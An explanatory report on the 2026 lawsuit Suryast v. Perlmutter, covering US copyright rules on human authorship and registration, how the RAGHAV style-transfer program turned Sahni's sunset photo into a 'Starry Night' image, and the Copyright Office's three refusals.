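# Suryast v. Perlmutter: the lawsuit over US copyright in an AI-made "Starry Night" image

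## What is the lawsuit about, and which copyright rules does it turn on?

*Suryast U.S. Enterprises, LLC v. Perlmutter* is a lawsuit over the US Copyright Office's refusal to register the copyright in "Suryast" (Hindi for "sunset"), a picture Ankit Sahni made with an AI painting program called RAGHAV. He gave the program a photograph he had taken of a sunset over a building (the base photo), Vincent van Gogh's "The Starry Night" as the picture whose look it should imitate (the style image), and a number for how much that look should change the photograph (the style strength). On 8 May 2026 his company, Suryast U.S. Enterprises, sued Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Office as Register of Copyrights, in the federal court for the Central District of California, in Los Angeles. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) gives the case number as 2:26-cv-4999. PetaPixel's *Artist Sues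 Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* reports that the company sued Perlmutter in her official capacity, so the suit is in substance against the Office.

Accounts of the case describe the picture differently. *Copyright Office Sued Over Rejection Of AI 'Starry Night' Art* (Moreno, 2026) calls it "artificial intelligence-generated artwork". The Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for copyright owners, calls it an "AI-generated image" in its digest *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026). PetaPixel, a photography news site, calls it "AI-enhanced". Sahni told the Office in 2023 that RAGHAV was an "assistive software tool", much like a camera or a photo editor.

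The dispute is about this difference in wording. If RAGHAV was a tool that Sahni used, he is the author of the image, as a photographer is the author of a photograph. If the program generated the image, there is no human author and, as US courts read the law, no copyright. Sahni has changed how he describes the program. His application named RAGHAV as a second author, and he asked to remove it only after the first refusal.

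The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a person who uses AI to assist their own creativity keeps the copyright in the result. It also concludes that there is no copyright in "purely AI-generated material", or where a person had too little control over the expressive elements. Which conclusion applies to Suryast depends on a few older rules, most of them in the Copyright Act of 1976.

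### What copyright protects

The basic rule is section 102(a) of the Act, in *Title 17* of the U.S. Code. It gives copyright to "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression" and lists eight categories of work. One category, "pictorial, graphic, and sculptural works", covers photographs and flat artwork like Suryast.

The "fixed" requirement is easy to meet. A work is fixed once the author, or someone acting with the author's authority, has put it into a form stable enough for people to perceive it for more than a passing moment. A photograph saved on a memory card meets this requirement, but an improvised tune that nobody records does not. Suryast exists as an image file, and the Office did not object on this ground in its final decision. The dispute is over the other words, "original works of authorship".

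Congress left those words undefined on purpose. The House committee behind the 1976 Act wanted to keep the standard of originality the courts already used, which does not require novelty, ingenuity or aesthetic merit. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court said that the author must have made the work rather than copied it, and must have put in at least a little creativity. A work fails the creativity requirement only if the creative spark is missing or "so trivial as to be virtually nonexistent". The alphabetical telephone listings in *Feist* failed, but an ordinary holiday snapshot will nearly always pass because the photographer chooses the angle and moment.

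That low bar helps Sahni only if the creativity came from a person. Courts have read "authorship" in Section 102(a) to mean human creation, although the section does not contain the word "human". Lawyers call this the human authorship requirement. In the leading example, Stephen Thaler tried to register an image with his "Creativity Machine" listed as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Thaler had claimed no creative contribution of his own, so, as IP & Media Law Updates pointed out, the appeals court expressly left open how much human direction is enough when a person uses AI as a tool, which is the question Sahni's case raises.

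Under section 102(b), copyright also never covers an idea, concept, process or method, however original. It covers expression, which the House committee described in its notes to the U.S. Code as the form in which an author has put intellectual concepts. A jeweller who makes a bee-shaped pin covered in gems can stop others from copying that pin, but not from making jewelled bee pins of their own, as a federal appeals court held in *Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry v. Kalpakian* (1971). A manner of painting is likewise unprotected, so anyone is free to use the swirling strokes of "The Starry Night".

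The rule is awkward for Sahni because much of what he did can be described as a short instruction to take this photograph and show it in that style, at this strength. The more his part resembles an instruction, the more it looks like an idea that somebody or something else carried out. The Office took that view of his choices. Sahni argues in the complaint that his choices produced particular features that a viewer can see in the finished picture.

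The last rule concerns derivative works, which build on earlier works. Section 101 defines them to include translations, film versions and "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". Under section 103(b), the copyright in a derivative work covers only what its author added. Someone who translates *Don Quixote* into English owns her English sentences but not the story, and another translator may start again from the Spanish. The House committee called this point "commonly misunderstood" and explained that copyright in a new version does not change whether the old material is under copyright.

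A work can be derivative of an earlier work even if the earlier one never had copyright. So Suryast could be a derivative work of both the base photo and *The Starry Night*, which Van Gogh finished in 1889.

How much the rule hurts Sahni depends on whether the base photo is a separate work. The Act's definition of "created" can support either side. When a work is prepared over time, whatever the author has fixed at a given moment counts as the work at that moment. But when the author prepares different versions, "each version constitutes a separate work". Sahni compares his photograph to a painter's sketch, an early stage of one picture. The Office treats the photograph as a separate work that was complete before Sahni used RAGHAV.

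The Office treats the sunset, the clouds and the building as part of the photograph, so it examines only the change from that image to Suryast, which RAGHAV carried out. Sahni counts what he did with his camera towards the authorship of the whole work.

### What registration adds

Copyright begins when the author fixes the work, with no form or fee required, so a photographer owns the copyright in a snapshot as soon as the camera saves it. Registration is the Copyright Office's formal record of a claim to copyright. *Benefits of Registration* (2024) explains that owners have federal protection without registration, but that Congress attached several advantages to it to encourage them to register, and to do so early.

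The Office's refusal therefore did not take a copyright away from Sahni. If Suryast is a work of human authorship, its copyright has existed since the day he made it. A certificate would not create a copyright in a work that lacks human authorship, but it does change a copyright owner's position in court.

Registration first affects access to the courts, because under section 411(a) the owner of a "United States work" cannot sue for infringement until registration "has been made". The House committee explained in the notes to the U.S. Code that an unregistered owner can have a valid claim against a copier and still be unable to enforce it in court. Judges disagreed for years about when registration "has been made", until the Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate Public Benefit Corp. v. Wall-Street.com, LLC* (2019) that the owner must wait for the Copyright Office to act on the claim. Sending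 in the application, the fee and a copy of the work is not enough. A photographer who finds her unregistered picture on a rival's website therefore usually cannot apply one day and sue the next.

A published work is a "United States work" if it first came out in the United States, alone or, with some conditions, at the same time as in another country. A work first published in a country with no copyright treaty relations also counts if all its authors are US nationals or live in the United States. An unpublished work counts only if all its authors meet that test. A French photographer whose picture first appeared only in Paris can sue an American copier without registering the picture, because it is not a United States work.

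Even for a US work, the owner does not always need a registration certificate to sue. Under section 411(a), an applicant who filed in proper form but was refused registration may still sue an infringer, provided the Register receives notice and a copy of the complaint. The Register then has sixty days to join the case and argue that the work does not qualify. If she does not join, the court can still decide the question.

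Congress wrote this to undo a 1958 appeals court ruling about a watch design, which had required refused applicants to sue the Register for a certificate before they could sue a copier. A refused applicant can now get a judge's opinion on whether a work qualifies by suing either an infringer, if there is one, or the Office. The company chose to sue the Office.

The second general effect, under section 410(c), is that a certificate is prima facie evidence that the copyright is valid and that the facts stated in the certificate are true. A court accepts both until the other side produces evidence against them. This presumption holds if the work was registered before its first publication or within five years after it. For later registrations, the judge decides how much weight the certificate deserves. If a poster company copies a registered photograph, the photographer can submit the certificate,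 and the company then has to show that something is wrong with the copyright.

The House committee noted that a copyright claim, unlike a patent claim, is not examined for basic validity before the certificate is issued. The committee wrote that the presumption of validity "merely orders the burdens of proof", and a defendant with good evidence can still overturn it.

Under section 410(d), a registration takes effect from the day the Office received an acceptable application, fee and copy of the work, however long the decision took. The same date applies if the Register refuses registration and a court later finds that the refusal was wrong. The date affects which kinds of damages an owner can claim.

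### The route through the Copyright Office

An examiner, called a registration specialist, first reviews each application. If the work qualifies and the paperwork is in order, the Office registers the claim. Otherwise, it must refuse and tell the applicant why. Sahni's application listed an "app" among the authors, so the specialist asked how he had used it. He answered with a 17-page description of the program and his part in making the picture.

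The *Reconsideration Procedure for Refusals to Register*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lets an applicant ask the Office up to two times to reconsider a refusal. Each request must be in writing, include a fee and be sent within three months of the date on the refusal. Sahni sent his first request two days before the deadline and his second on the last day.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's guide for applicants, *Requests for Reconsideration*, a staff attorney who took no part in the original examination handles the first request. The Office is supposed to send any second refusal within four months. Sahni waited more than six, but an applicant gains nothing if the refusal is late.

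The second request goes to the Review Board, whose three members are the Register, the Office's General Counsel (either may send a deputy) and a person the Register picks. The Board considers the claim afresh, using the written submissions and earlier correspondence. The applicant has to answer the reasons in the latest refusal, which in Sahni's case differed slightly from those in the first. General Counsel Suzanne Wilson and two other Office officials, Maria Strong and Mark Gray, signed the Suryast decision, but Perlmutter did not.

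A Review Board decision sets no precedent, so another applicant who used a style program on a photograph can argue the same point again. The decision is, however, "final agency action", which means the Office has finished with the claim and the applicant may go to federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs court review of federal agency decisions. The judge then decides whether the Office acted arbitrarily or against the law, which is a narrower question than whether the judge would have registered the picture.

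### Timeline

The dates up to December 2023 come from the Review Board's decision, *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023). IP & Media Law Updates gives the application date as 2022, but the Office's record gives it as December 2021.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2021 | Sahni applies to register Suryast |
| 28 February 2022 | The Office asks how he used RAGHAV |
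| 14 April 2022 | Sahni sends his description |
| 29 June 2022 | The Office refuses registration |
| 27 September 2022 | Sahni makes his first request for reconsideration |
| 10 April 2023 | The Office refuses again |
| 10 July 2023 | Sahni makes his second request |
| 11 December 2023 | The Review Board issues the final refusal |
| 8 May 2026 | The company sues in Los Angeles |

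## How was the image made, and what did the software decide?

Sahni made Suryast in about 2020, using a base photo he had taken with his phone that year. In his *Affidavit of Ankit Sahni*, sworn in May 2025 for a Canadian court case about the same image, he said he took the photo with this use in mind and framed it so that the sky fills the upper two thirds. Masutani (2023), in *Generating a Body of Generative AI Case Law*, describes the photo as showing the sun among orange-tinted clouds, just starting to dip below a building's roofline.

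Sahni said he chose "The Starry Night" for its patterns and brush strokes, which RAGHAV could learn, and because both pictures have a sky and buildings. In its *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Applicant*, CIPPIC, the University of Ottawa technology law clinic that brought the Canadian case, calls the painting a very common choice for this kind of software. Tutorials often feature it, and some public programs include it as a default example.

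Sahni did not disclose the style strength to the U.S. Copyright Office or in his affidavit. He told the Canadian court that he had considered how the features of the two pictures would merge. Without the number and its scale, nobody else can tell how high he set it, though Masutani calls the result "heavily stylized".

Sahni does not claim to have edited Suryast after the program produced it, so everything in it came from the two input pictures, the number he chose or the program.

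### The program

RAGHAV performs neural style transfer, a technique in which a neural network renders the content of one image in the look of another. Masutani reports that an engineer, Raghav Gupta, developed the app for Sahni and that it has Gupta's name. Sahni's Canadian lawyers, Deeth Williams Wall, also call Gupta its creator in their *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Respondent*.

The US Office knew less. Its Review Board noted that the record did not show who had built RAGHAV, and that Sahni did not claim to have built it. He had told the Office that the program used "a variant of Neural Style Transfer" from a Google research paper. He said it was trained first in image recognition on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures, and then on a second set of "content and style images".

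RAGHAV's code and settings are not in the public record. The best guide to how it works is the paper Sahni named, *Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network* (2017), by Ghiasi, Lee and colleagues, though the word "variant" means RAGHAV may differ from it. The paper's method was fast and flexible for its time. Current image editors, such as the one in ChatGPT, follow typed instructions and involve chance, so the same request can produce different pictures, as Sahni showed the Canadian court by repeating his prompts.

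### How the technique works

The method measures how much two pictures differ in content and, separately, how much they differ in style. Both measures use a network that can already recognise objects in photographs. The network passes a picture through layers of filters, and each filter produces a number, called an activation, at each position in the picture. Williams, CIPPIC's expert, explained to the Canadian court in *Affidavit of Phillip Mitchell Williams* that the early layers pick up texture and colour, and the later ones pick up shapes, objects and the overall scene.

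Two pictures have similar content if their activations in the later layers are close. Ghiasi and colleagues measure the difference like this:

content loss = Σ (1/n) ‖f(x) − f(c)‖²

Here x is the finished picture, c is the photograph, f stands for the activations in one layer, and n is the number of units in that layer. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between matching activations. The Σ adds the results for the chosen layers.

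The formula for style is similar, but it uses the early layers and compares averages:

style loss = Σ (1/n) ‖G[f(x)] − G[f(s)]‖²

Here s is the style image and G is the Gram matrix, a table that records how strongly each pair of filters responds together, on average, across the picture. If one filter responds to yellow and another to curves, a painting full of yellow curves will have a high entry for that pair. The entry does not depend on where the curves are, so the style loss captures the look of Van Gogh's strokes but not the position of his moon.

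The aim is to minimize content loss + λ × style loss, where λ (lambda) sets how much style counts. Earlier programs did this slowly, by repeatedly adjusting the pixels of a single picture. Ghiasi and colleagues used the losses only to train two networks, which then process a user's picture in one pass.

The style prediction network reduces a 256-by-256-pixel version of the painting to 768 numbers, then to 100, and expands those into 2,758 numbers that describe the style.

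The style transfer network reads the photograph. Its layers shrink the picture to a quarter of its width and height, process it, and enlarge it again. The last layer produces the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The filters are the same for every painting, but the network adjusts their activations to suit the chosen style:

z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Here, z is a filter's activation at one position, μ (mu) is the mean of that filter's activations over the whole picture, and σ (sigma) is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. Subtracting μ and dividing by σ removes the filter's original level and spread. Then γ (gamma) sets a new spread and β (beta) sets a new level, giving the adjusted activation z′.

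The γ and β values are the 2,758 numbers from the first network. "The Starry Night" affects the result only through these values, so the program does not paste any piece of the painting into the photograph. The values make some filters count for more in the next layer and others for less. A low enough β can reduce a filter's entire output to zero, because most layers turn negative numbers into zero.

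Ghiasi and colleagues trained the networks on photographs from ImageNet and 79,433 paintings from the Painter by Numbers collection. They trained another version on 5,640 images of textures instead of paintings. In both cases they randomly flipped, resized, cropped and recoloured the style images to add variety.

The trained networks handled unfamiliar paintings about as well as familiar ones. In a test with 1,024 paintings of each kind, the average style loss was 19,500 for the unfamiliar paintings and 20,800 for the familiar ones. Results on unfamiliar paintings improved as the training set grew, up to about 16,000 paintings. If RAGHAV's developers followed the paper closely, the program could probably have imitated "The Starry Night" even if the painting was not in its training set.

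### How the strength setting works

Ghiasi and colleagues found that when they used the photograph as its own style image, the network reproduced the photograph. This gave them one set of γ and β values that left the photograph as it was and another that applied the painting's style in full. To vary the style's strength, they took a weighted average of the two sets, with equal weights at half strength.

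As an invented example, suppose a filter has activations of 2, 4 and 6 at three points in the photograph, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.63. Suppose the painting's values for this filter are γ = 3 and β = 10. At full strength, the activation of 2 becomes 3 × (2 − 4)/1.63 + 10, or about 6.3. Values of γ = 1.63 and β = 4 would leave the activations unchanged, so half strength uses the midpoints, γ = 2.32 and β = 7.

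| Strength | γ | β | Adjusted activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63 | 4 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Half | 2.32 | 7 | 4.2, 7, 9.8 |
| Full | 3 | 10 | 6.3, 10, 13.7 |

The half-strength row follows the paper's method, with one simplification. Ghiasi and colleagues showed that the photograph's own values reproduce the finished picture, and the example assumes they also leave this one filter unchanged. A real filter has thousands of activations, and the adjusted numbers then pass through many more layers, so half strength differs from laying a half-transparent Van Gogh version over the photograph.

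Williams described the setting differently, saying that the user changes the weights of the style loss and the content loss, and that small changes may produce significantly different pictures. Weights of that kind belong to the older method, which adjusts the pixels of a single picture. He illustrated his point with a row of pictures from Ghiasi and colleagues, but they had made those pictures by blending γ and β values. In their method, the weight of the style loss stays fixed after training, and a small change in the user's number should normally change the picture only slightly.

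### What Sahni fixed and what the network computed

If RAGHAV worked as the paper describes, the work divided roughly as follows.

| Part of the picture | What Sahni fixed | What the network computed |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The sunset, clouds and building in front of his camera | How clearly each of them comes through |
| Framing | The viewpoint, with sky in the upper two thirds | Small shifts in outlines |
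| Style | The choice of "The Starry Night" | The γ and β values that stand for its look |
| Strength | One number for the whole picture | The effect of that number on every filter |
| Brush strokes | Nothing directly | Their shape, direction and position |
| Local colour | The photograph's colours, as a starting point | The final colour of every pixel |
| Texture | Nothing directly | The surface pattern of the sky and building |

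Sahni has attributed most of what is in the last three rows to the program. He told Chaturvedi, in *A.I. Paintings*, that RAGHAV "chooses and creates the brush strokes and colour palette". His Canadian lawyers argued that it makes decisions about tone, hue and shade. He wanted the court in the Canadian case to accept RAGHAV as a co-author, so he had a reason to emphasise its role.

In the US complaint, Sahni emphasises his own part. According to the passages PetaPixel quotes, the base photo determined that the work would have buildings, a sunset and a large area of sky, and where they would be. Sahni then used RAGHAV to "modify" the photo, keeping these elements and adding the colours, broad strokes and curved lines of Van Gogh's style. This is consistent with the table if "Van Gogh's style" means the general look, because Sahni chose that look but not where each curve would go.

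The paper's method also gave the user few ways to be more specific. The choice of painting and the strength setting affected the whole picture. As published, the method did not let a user ask for swirls only in the sky, or for the sunset to stay orange. Ghiasi and colleagues listed keeping the photograph's original colours and limiting the style to one region as possible improvements for later work.

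### Would the same inputs give the same picture?

If RAGHAV follows the paper by Ghiasi and colleagues, the same photograph, painting and number should produce the same picture every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The paper's specifications for the two networks include no random input. Training involves chance, because the networks start from random values and the style images undergo random changes, but once trained, the networks do the same arithmetic every time.

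Williams told the Canadian court that generative models in general, unlike filters in Adobe Photoshop, do not give the same result each time. He showed several different pictures that the program Stable Diffusion had made from one prompt about an astronaut on a horse. His evidence supports this claim for Stable Diffusion, which starts each picture from random noise, but the network in the paper starts from the photograph. Sahni's repeated prompts show only that ChatGPT's pictures vary.

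Another statement in the Canadian case could mislead readers. Deeth Williams Wall, citing Gupta, wrote that RAGHAV can give "a different output each time for the same content image". The sentence is about changing the style and doesn't cover running the program again with the same inputs. Gupta's developers may have added some randomness to their variant, and running RAGHAV twice with the same inputs would be a simple way to check.

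Even if the program is repeatable, a first-time user cannot predict where each stroke will fall. CIPPIC quotes Gupta as saying that the user "may not be able to control what image the RAGHAV will generate". With a repeatable program, though, the user can change the number and see exactly what difference that makes. Someone who compared twenty settings and kept the best would have had more influence on the picture than someone who accepted the first result. In his affidavit, Sahni describes choosing one value and does not mention trying others.

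### How much of the photograph's layout survives?

Suryast keeps most of what was in the original photograph. Masutani writes that the sun is still the focal point and the building still has its slatted privacy fence, while the clouds now swirl in patterns.

Nothing in the style transfer process would move the building from one side of the picture to the other. In training, the content loss rises when the shapes and objects in the finished picture no longer resemble those in the photograph. The transfer network also keeps its activations in the same arrangement as the photograph, because each filter works on a small patch and its result stays in the corresponding place. The formula then uses the same γ and β for a filter at every position. In the example above, the third point has the highest activation at every strength.

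The network is less likely to preserve colours and fine details. The content loss uses the later layers, which respond more to objects than to exact shades, so the network can recolour a cloud without increasing the loss much. At high strength, a thin railing or a distant window might disappear into the strokes.

The Review Board wrote that RAGHAV, not Sahni, controlled where the sunset, clouds and building would be placed, whether they would appear and what colours they would have. The paper supports this for colours but not for placement, because the elements stay close to where they were in the photograph. Whether an element appears depends on both Sahni and the program, since the photograph supplies it but the strength setting and the network affect how recognisable it remains.

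Sahni's framing could even affect the colours. The formula uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole picture, so a different crop would have changed both, and therefore how the software treated every cloud. He could hardly have predicted that effect in detail.

### A new image or a filter?

The Office said that RAGHAV "generates a new image" from features of the two pictures, rather than laying one over the other like a visual filter. It based this largely on Sahni's first description of the program, but he later compared RAGHAV to a filter that mechanically applies colours, shapes and style as directed, much as Photoshop adds shades of red and blue to a photograph.

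Judging by the paper, the Office is right that the program does not overlay the painting on the photograph. The program's last layer calculates every pixel, producing strokes that appear neither in the photograph nor at the same spot in Van Gogh's painting. But ordinary filters also calculate new pixels. Williams gave the example of a blur filter that replaces each pixel with the average of a nine-pixel square. The result is also a new image file, but few people would call it a new picture. The word "generates" therefore does not show how much the program contributed.

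Sahni's comparison fits several features of the method. The program starts from one photograph, keeps its layout, has a single strength setting, and probably gives the same result each time. IP & Media Law Updates similarly notes that the complaint alleges the tool edited Sahni's own work, whereas a text-to-image tool makes an entirely new picture from a written description.

The comparison is weaker on the words "as directed". A Photoshop user who adds red has picked the colour, whereas Sahni picked a painting and the network determined which colours and strokes to use and where. Also, a programmer writes the rule for a blur, while the rules in a style transfer network come from training on thousands of pictures.

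The Office also argued that RAGHAV's interpretation of the photograph depended on its training images. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the style loss was lower for paintings that resembled some in the training set, but also that the version trained only on textures produced pictures that looked similar to those from the version trained on paintings. The choice of training images may therefore have affected the look of Suryast less than the Office suggested.

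The researchers defined style transfer as "creating a stylized image" from a photograph and a painting, and also wrote that the network "transforms the photograph". Both phrases fit Suryast, because the program transformed Sahni's photograph with strokes and colours that it calculated.

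## Why did the Copyright Office refuse to register it?

The Copyright Office refused to register Suryast three times, each time finding too little human authorship in the picture, but its explanation changed. In June 2022 the Office said it could not separate Sahni's contribution from that of the AI program, RAGHAV. In April 2023 it called Suryast a derivative work whose new material came from the program. In December 2023 the Review Board decided that Sahni had too little creative control over what the program did. Sahni's account also changed, and the Board cited his early descriptions of RAGHAV against his later ones.

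### The application and the examiner's questions

On the form he filed on 1 December 2021, Sahni credited himself with "photograph, 2-D artwork" and RAGHAV with "2-D artwork". He gave the program's "year born" as 2020, described its share as a work made for hire and named himself as the only owner. A work made for hire is usually something an employee creates on the job, and US law treats the employer as its author. Sahni's entry doesn't fit that rule well, because he named the program that did the work as the author. He may have wanted to explain how he could own the whole picture when the program had made part of it.

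Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi, deliberately listed RAGHAV as an author. He told Chaturvedi that he was inspired by DABUS, an AI system that Stephen Thaler, with the law professor Ryan Abbott, asked patent offices to recognise as an inventor. CIPPIC notes that Sahni calls his attempts to register Suryast in several countries "legal test cases". He had to list RAGHAV to test whether an office would accept an AI author.

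*Affidavit of Gareth Spanglett* reproduces the letter that the US examiner sent on 28 February 2022. Spanglett was a trainee lawyer at CIPPIC, Sahni's opponent in Canada, but the Copyright Office wrote the letter. The examiner asked Sahni to describe each step from the photograph to the finished picture, explain how he had interacted with the program, and say why RAGHAV was a co-author.

The examiner also said that, in the Office's experience, programs "of this sort" measured and copied a real-life image, and the people running them made "copying decisions, not creative artistic decisions". The examiner called such people "copyists and craftsmen", however skilled, and said Sahni had to show that he did not fit "this nearly unexceptional mold".

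That description fits a scanner better than style transfer. The examiner suspected that the machine had copied so closely that nobody was an author. By the end, the Office was objecting to almost the opposite, that the program, rather than Sahni, had made a new picture.

Sahni replied on 14 April, the last day of his 45-day deadline. His reply was 17 pages long, and he spent most of the first seven explaining how neural networks work, starting with the biological neuron. He then introduced the style strength under the heading "Creative Aspects of the specific Neural Style Transfer algorithm", but a few pages later he listed it among his own creative choices.

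Sahni's reply made two claims that are hard to reconcile. He wrote that his choice of photograph, painting and number "cumulatively resulted in" Suryast, which was "the direct outcome" of his creative expression. But he also wrote that he had named RAGHAV as co-author because its "contribution is distinct, disparate and independent" from his. Spanglett reads the same page as an admission that the program determines the brush strokes, colours and placement of elements. That is an opponent's paraphrase, but the Office later reached much the same view.

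### June 2022: no way to separate the two

The Office refused the application on 29 June 2022. It did not deny that Sahni had contributed something, but it objected that "this human authorship cannot be distinguished or separated from the final work" that the program had produced.

The Office probably cared whether the human and AI contributions could be separated because it registers only the human part of a work of mixed origin. If an author writes the text of a comic book and uses AI for the pictures, for example, the Office can register the text and exclude the pictures. Suryast can't be divided this way because every pixel depends on both the photograph and the program.

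Alex Garens, a lawyer at Day Pitney in Boston, asked the Office to reconsider on 27 September. He argued that the human authorship requirement "does not and cannot mean" that a human must create the entire work. He also asked the Office to take RAGHAV off the form and list Sahni as the only author of "photograph, 2-D artwork". This would have credited the program's share of the work to Sahni rather than leaving it out of the claim, as a disclaimer would have done.

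Garens relied on *SHL Imaging v. Artisan House*, a 2000 case about a photographer's pictures of mirrored frames. Managing IP's *US Copyright Office refuses AI-assisted ‘derivative’ work* reports his argument that using RAGHAV was "no different" from altering an existing image with a camera, photo-editing software or a traditional filter.

### The March 2023 guidance

While that request was pending, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) took effect on 16 March. It set out how examiners should treat works containing AI-generated material.

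Examiners first ask who supplied the "traditional elements of authorship", which include artistic expression, selection and arrangement. A person may have supplied them and used the computer only to assist, or the machine may have come up with them and carried them out. The Office first raised this question about computers in its annual report for 1965.

The Office also uses language from *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court accepted that a photographer can be an author. The Office asks whether the AI's contribution is "mechanical reproduction" or comes from the author's "own original mental conception", to which the author "gave visible form". The answer depends on how the program works and how the applicant used it, so the Office decides case by case.

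In one example, a user asks an AI program for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. She can expect the poem to mention copyright and sound like Shakespeare, but the program determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line. The Office compares her request to a customer's instructions to a commissioned artist. By contrast, an artist who edits an image in Photoshop remains its author, as does a musician who uses guitar pedals on a recording. The Office adds in a footnote that Photoshop's AI features are subject to the same test as any other AI program, so merely naming a familiar product doesn't help an applicant.

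None of these examples closely matches Suryast. The Office said a work containing AI material can qualify if a person arranges the material creatively or alters it enough after the program produces it. Sahni instead made a photograph first and then had the program alter it. The Office came closest to this situation when it remarked that authors have long used tools to "recast, transform, or adapt their expressive authorship", but there too it said that what matters is how much creative control the person had over the expression.

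Under the guidance, applicants must also disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what the human author contributed. They must disclaim any AI content that is more than trivial, which means excluding it from the claim with a short description. They should not list an AI program as an author or co-author just because they used it.

Sahni had done that fifteen months earlier, before the Office published any such instruction. He was not at fault over disclosure, because he had told the Office about RAGHAV from the start, but he had not disclaimed the program's work.

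### April 2023: a derivative work

The Office refused again on 10 April, less than four weeks after the guidance took effect. It now called Suryast a classic case of derivative authorship because it was a digital adaptation of a photograph. In a derivative work, the Office examines only what the new author added. It found that the new material came from "the RAGHAV app, and not Mr. Sahni" or any other human, so there was nothing to register. Taking RAGHAV's name off the form would not have changed the result.

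This objection differed from the one in June 2022 and is difficult to reconcile with it. The Office had first said that it could not separate the human part from the machine's part, but it now treated the photograph as the human part and everything that had changed as the machine's.

The Office rejected the comparison with *SHL Imaging* because the photographs in that case were not derivative works. Nothing in the court's decision suggested that the photographer had edited the pictures with software after taking them.

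Sahni told Managing IP that the new ground for refusal surprised him. "It wasn't contended anywhere in the previous refusal," he said. He argued that an author makes many intermediate versions before the final work, and that calling each one a derivative of the last is a fallacy. He also said that choosing a filter and its settings takes "much more effort than simply using a mobile phone" to take a picture. That argument was unlikely to help, because the examiner had already told him that the Office does not consider effort. The Office later invited him to register only the base photo, which he had taken with his phone.

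Garens's more practical objection was that film, video and music producers widely use AI-powered filters, and that the Office's reasoning would probably leave the output of any such filter unprotected. Producers would then either avoid the tools or stop telling the Office about them. The guidance describes penalties that could deter such concealment, but they apply only if someone discovers it. The Office can cancel a registration if it learns that the applicant left out essential information, and a court can disregard one if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information that hid a reason for refusal.

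### Sahni's second request

Garens wrote again on 10 July 2023, making three arguments. The first was that RAGHAV was an assistive tool and that Sahni had made the creative decisions, choosing his inputs from "nearly infinite permutations and possibilities".

The second was that a viewer could see Sahni's authorship in the picture. Garens pointed to the sunset, the clouds, the contours of the building, the sky filling the upper two thirds, and the "precise and deliberate style" of *The Starry Night*.

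The third answered the April refusal directly. Garens said that Suryast was not a derivative work because it was not "substantially similar" to the photograph, which was only a sketch for it. Garens argued that the Office should therefore consider everything Sahni had done, from taking the photograph onwards, as steps in making one work.

The second and third arguments weaken each other, because the more of the photograph's sunset, clouds and building a viewer can recognise in Suryast, the harder it is to say that the two pictures are not substantially similar. The Review Board did not address similarity and dealt with the photograph in another way.

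### December 2023: the Board's reasoning

The U.S. Copyright Office's Review Board first reasoned that the photograph was a separate work because Sahni had fixed it separately from Suryast. The Board did not discuss the part of the statutory definition that covers works an author prepares over time, which best supports the comparison with a sketch.

With the photograph set aside, Sahni needed some other contribution, so the Board examined how he had used the program.

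By his own account, Sahni supplied two pictures and a strength setting, and changed nothing afterwards. The Board concluded that RAGHAV, not Sahni, determined how to combine the pictures at that strength. It also found that the program controlled whether a sunset, clouds and a building would appear, as well as their placement and colours. The finding about whether they would appear fits poorly with the program's design. RAGHAV is designed to produce an image with the same content as the base photo, so the photographer determines much of what appears.

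The Board gave Sahni no credit for developing or training RAGHAV because he did not claim to have built it. Spanglett, citing an earlier press interview, says Sahni commissioned the program in 2019, but paying an engineer to write a program is different from controlling a particular picture it makes.

The Board then considered the choice of style strength on its own and found it too trivial to protect, citing the minimum creativity required by *Feist*. It also cited an example from the *Compendium*, the Office's manual for examiners, in which edits that improve a photograph's colour and tone and remove noise do not qualify for copyright.

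Sahni argued that the combination of his choices deserved protection. The Board replied that the combination amounted only to an idea, "an altered version of his photograph in the style of The Starry Night", and that the program had supplied the expression.

The Board concluded that Sahni had "exerted insufficient creative control" over RAGHAV's creation of the picture. This uses the language of the March guidance and sets a different requirement from the earlier refusals. Sahni would have had to identify which part of the image was his to meet the June 2022 objection, and show human authorship in the changes to meet the April 2023 one. The Board wanted him to show that he had controlled how the program made the changes.

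### The filter fallback

The Board thought Garens's comparison with Photoshop "inaccurately minimizes RAGHAV's role". It added in a footnote that it would have reached the same conclusion even if the comparison were right, because selecting the strength of a visual filter "by itself" is not creative enough for copyright.

Sahni could therefore win the argument over whether RAGHAV is a filter and still lose. The fallback argument does not depend on AI. Under it, someone who darkened her own photograph by moving one slider would keep the copyright in the photograph but gain no new copyright in the darker version.

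The footnote deals only with Sahni's choice of strength for the style transfer. For his choice of painting, the Board had to rely on its separate finding that his choices were an idea.

### The offer to register the photograph

The Board told Sahni that he was "welcome to apply to register his photograph", provided it met the usual requirements. He would have to file a new application and deposit the photograph itself, because an applicant must deposit a complete copy of the work he claims, and Sahni had deposited Suryast.

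This differs from the usual treatment of a work that contains AI material. The Board said that, as of 2023, the Office had granted about 100 applications for such works, with the AI-generated parts disclaimed. It offered the figure as evidence that case-by-case review produces different outcomes. It did not say how many applications the Office had refused, so the figure gives no success rate. The Office receives roughly half a million applications of all kinds a year, so the 100 are equal to about one in 5,000 of a year's total.

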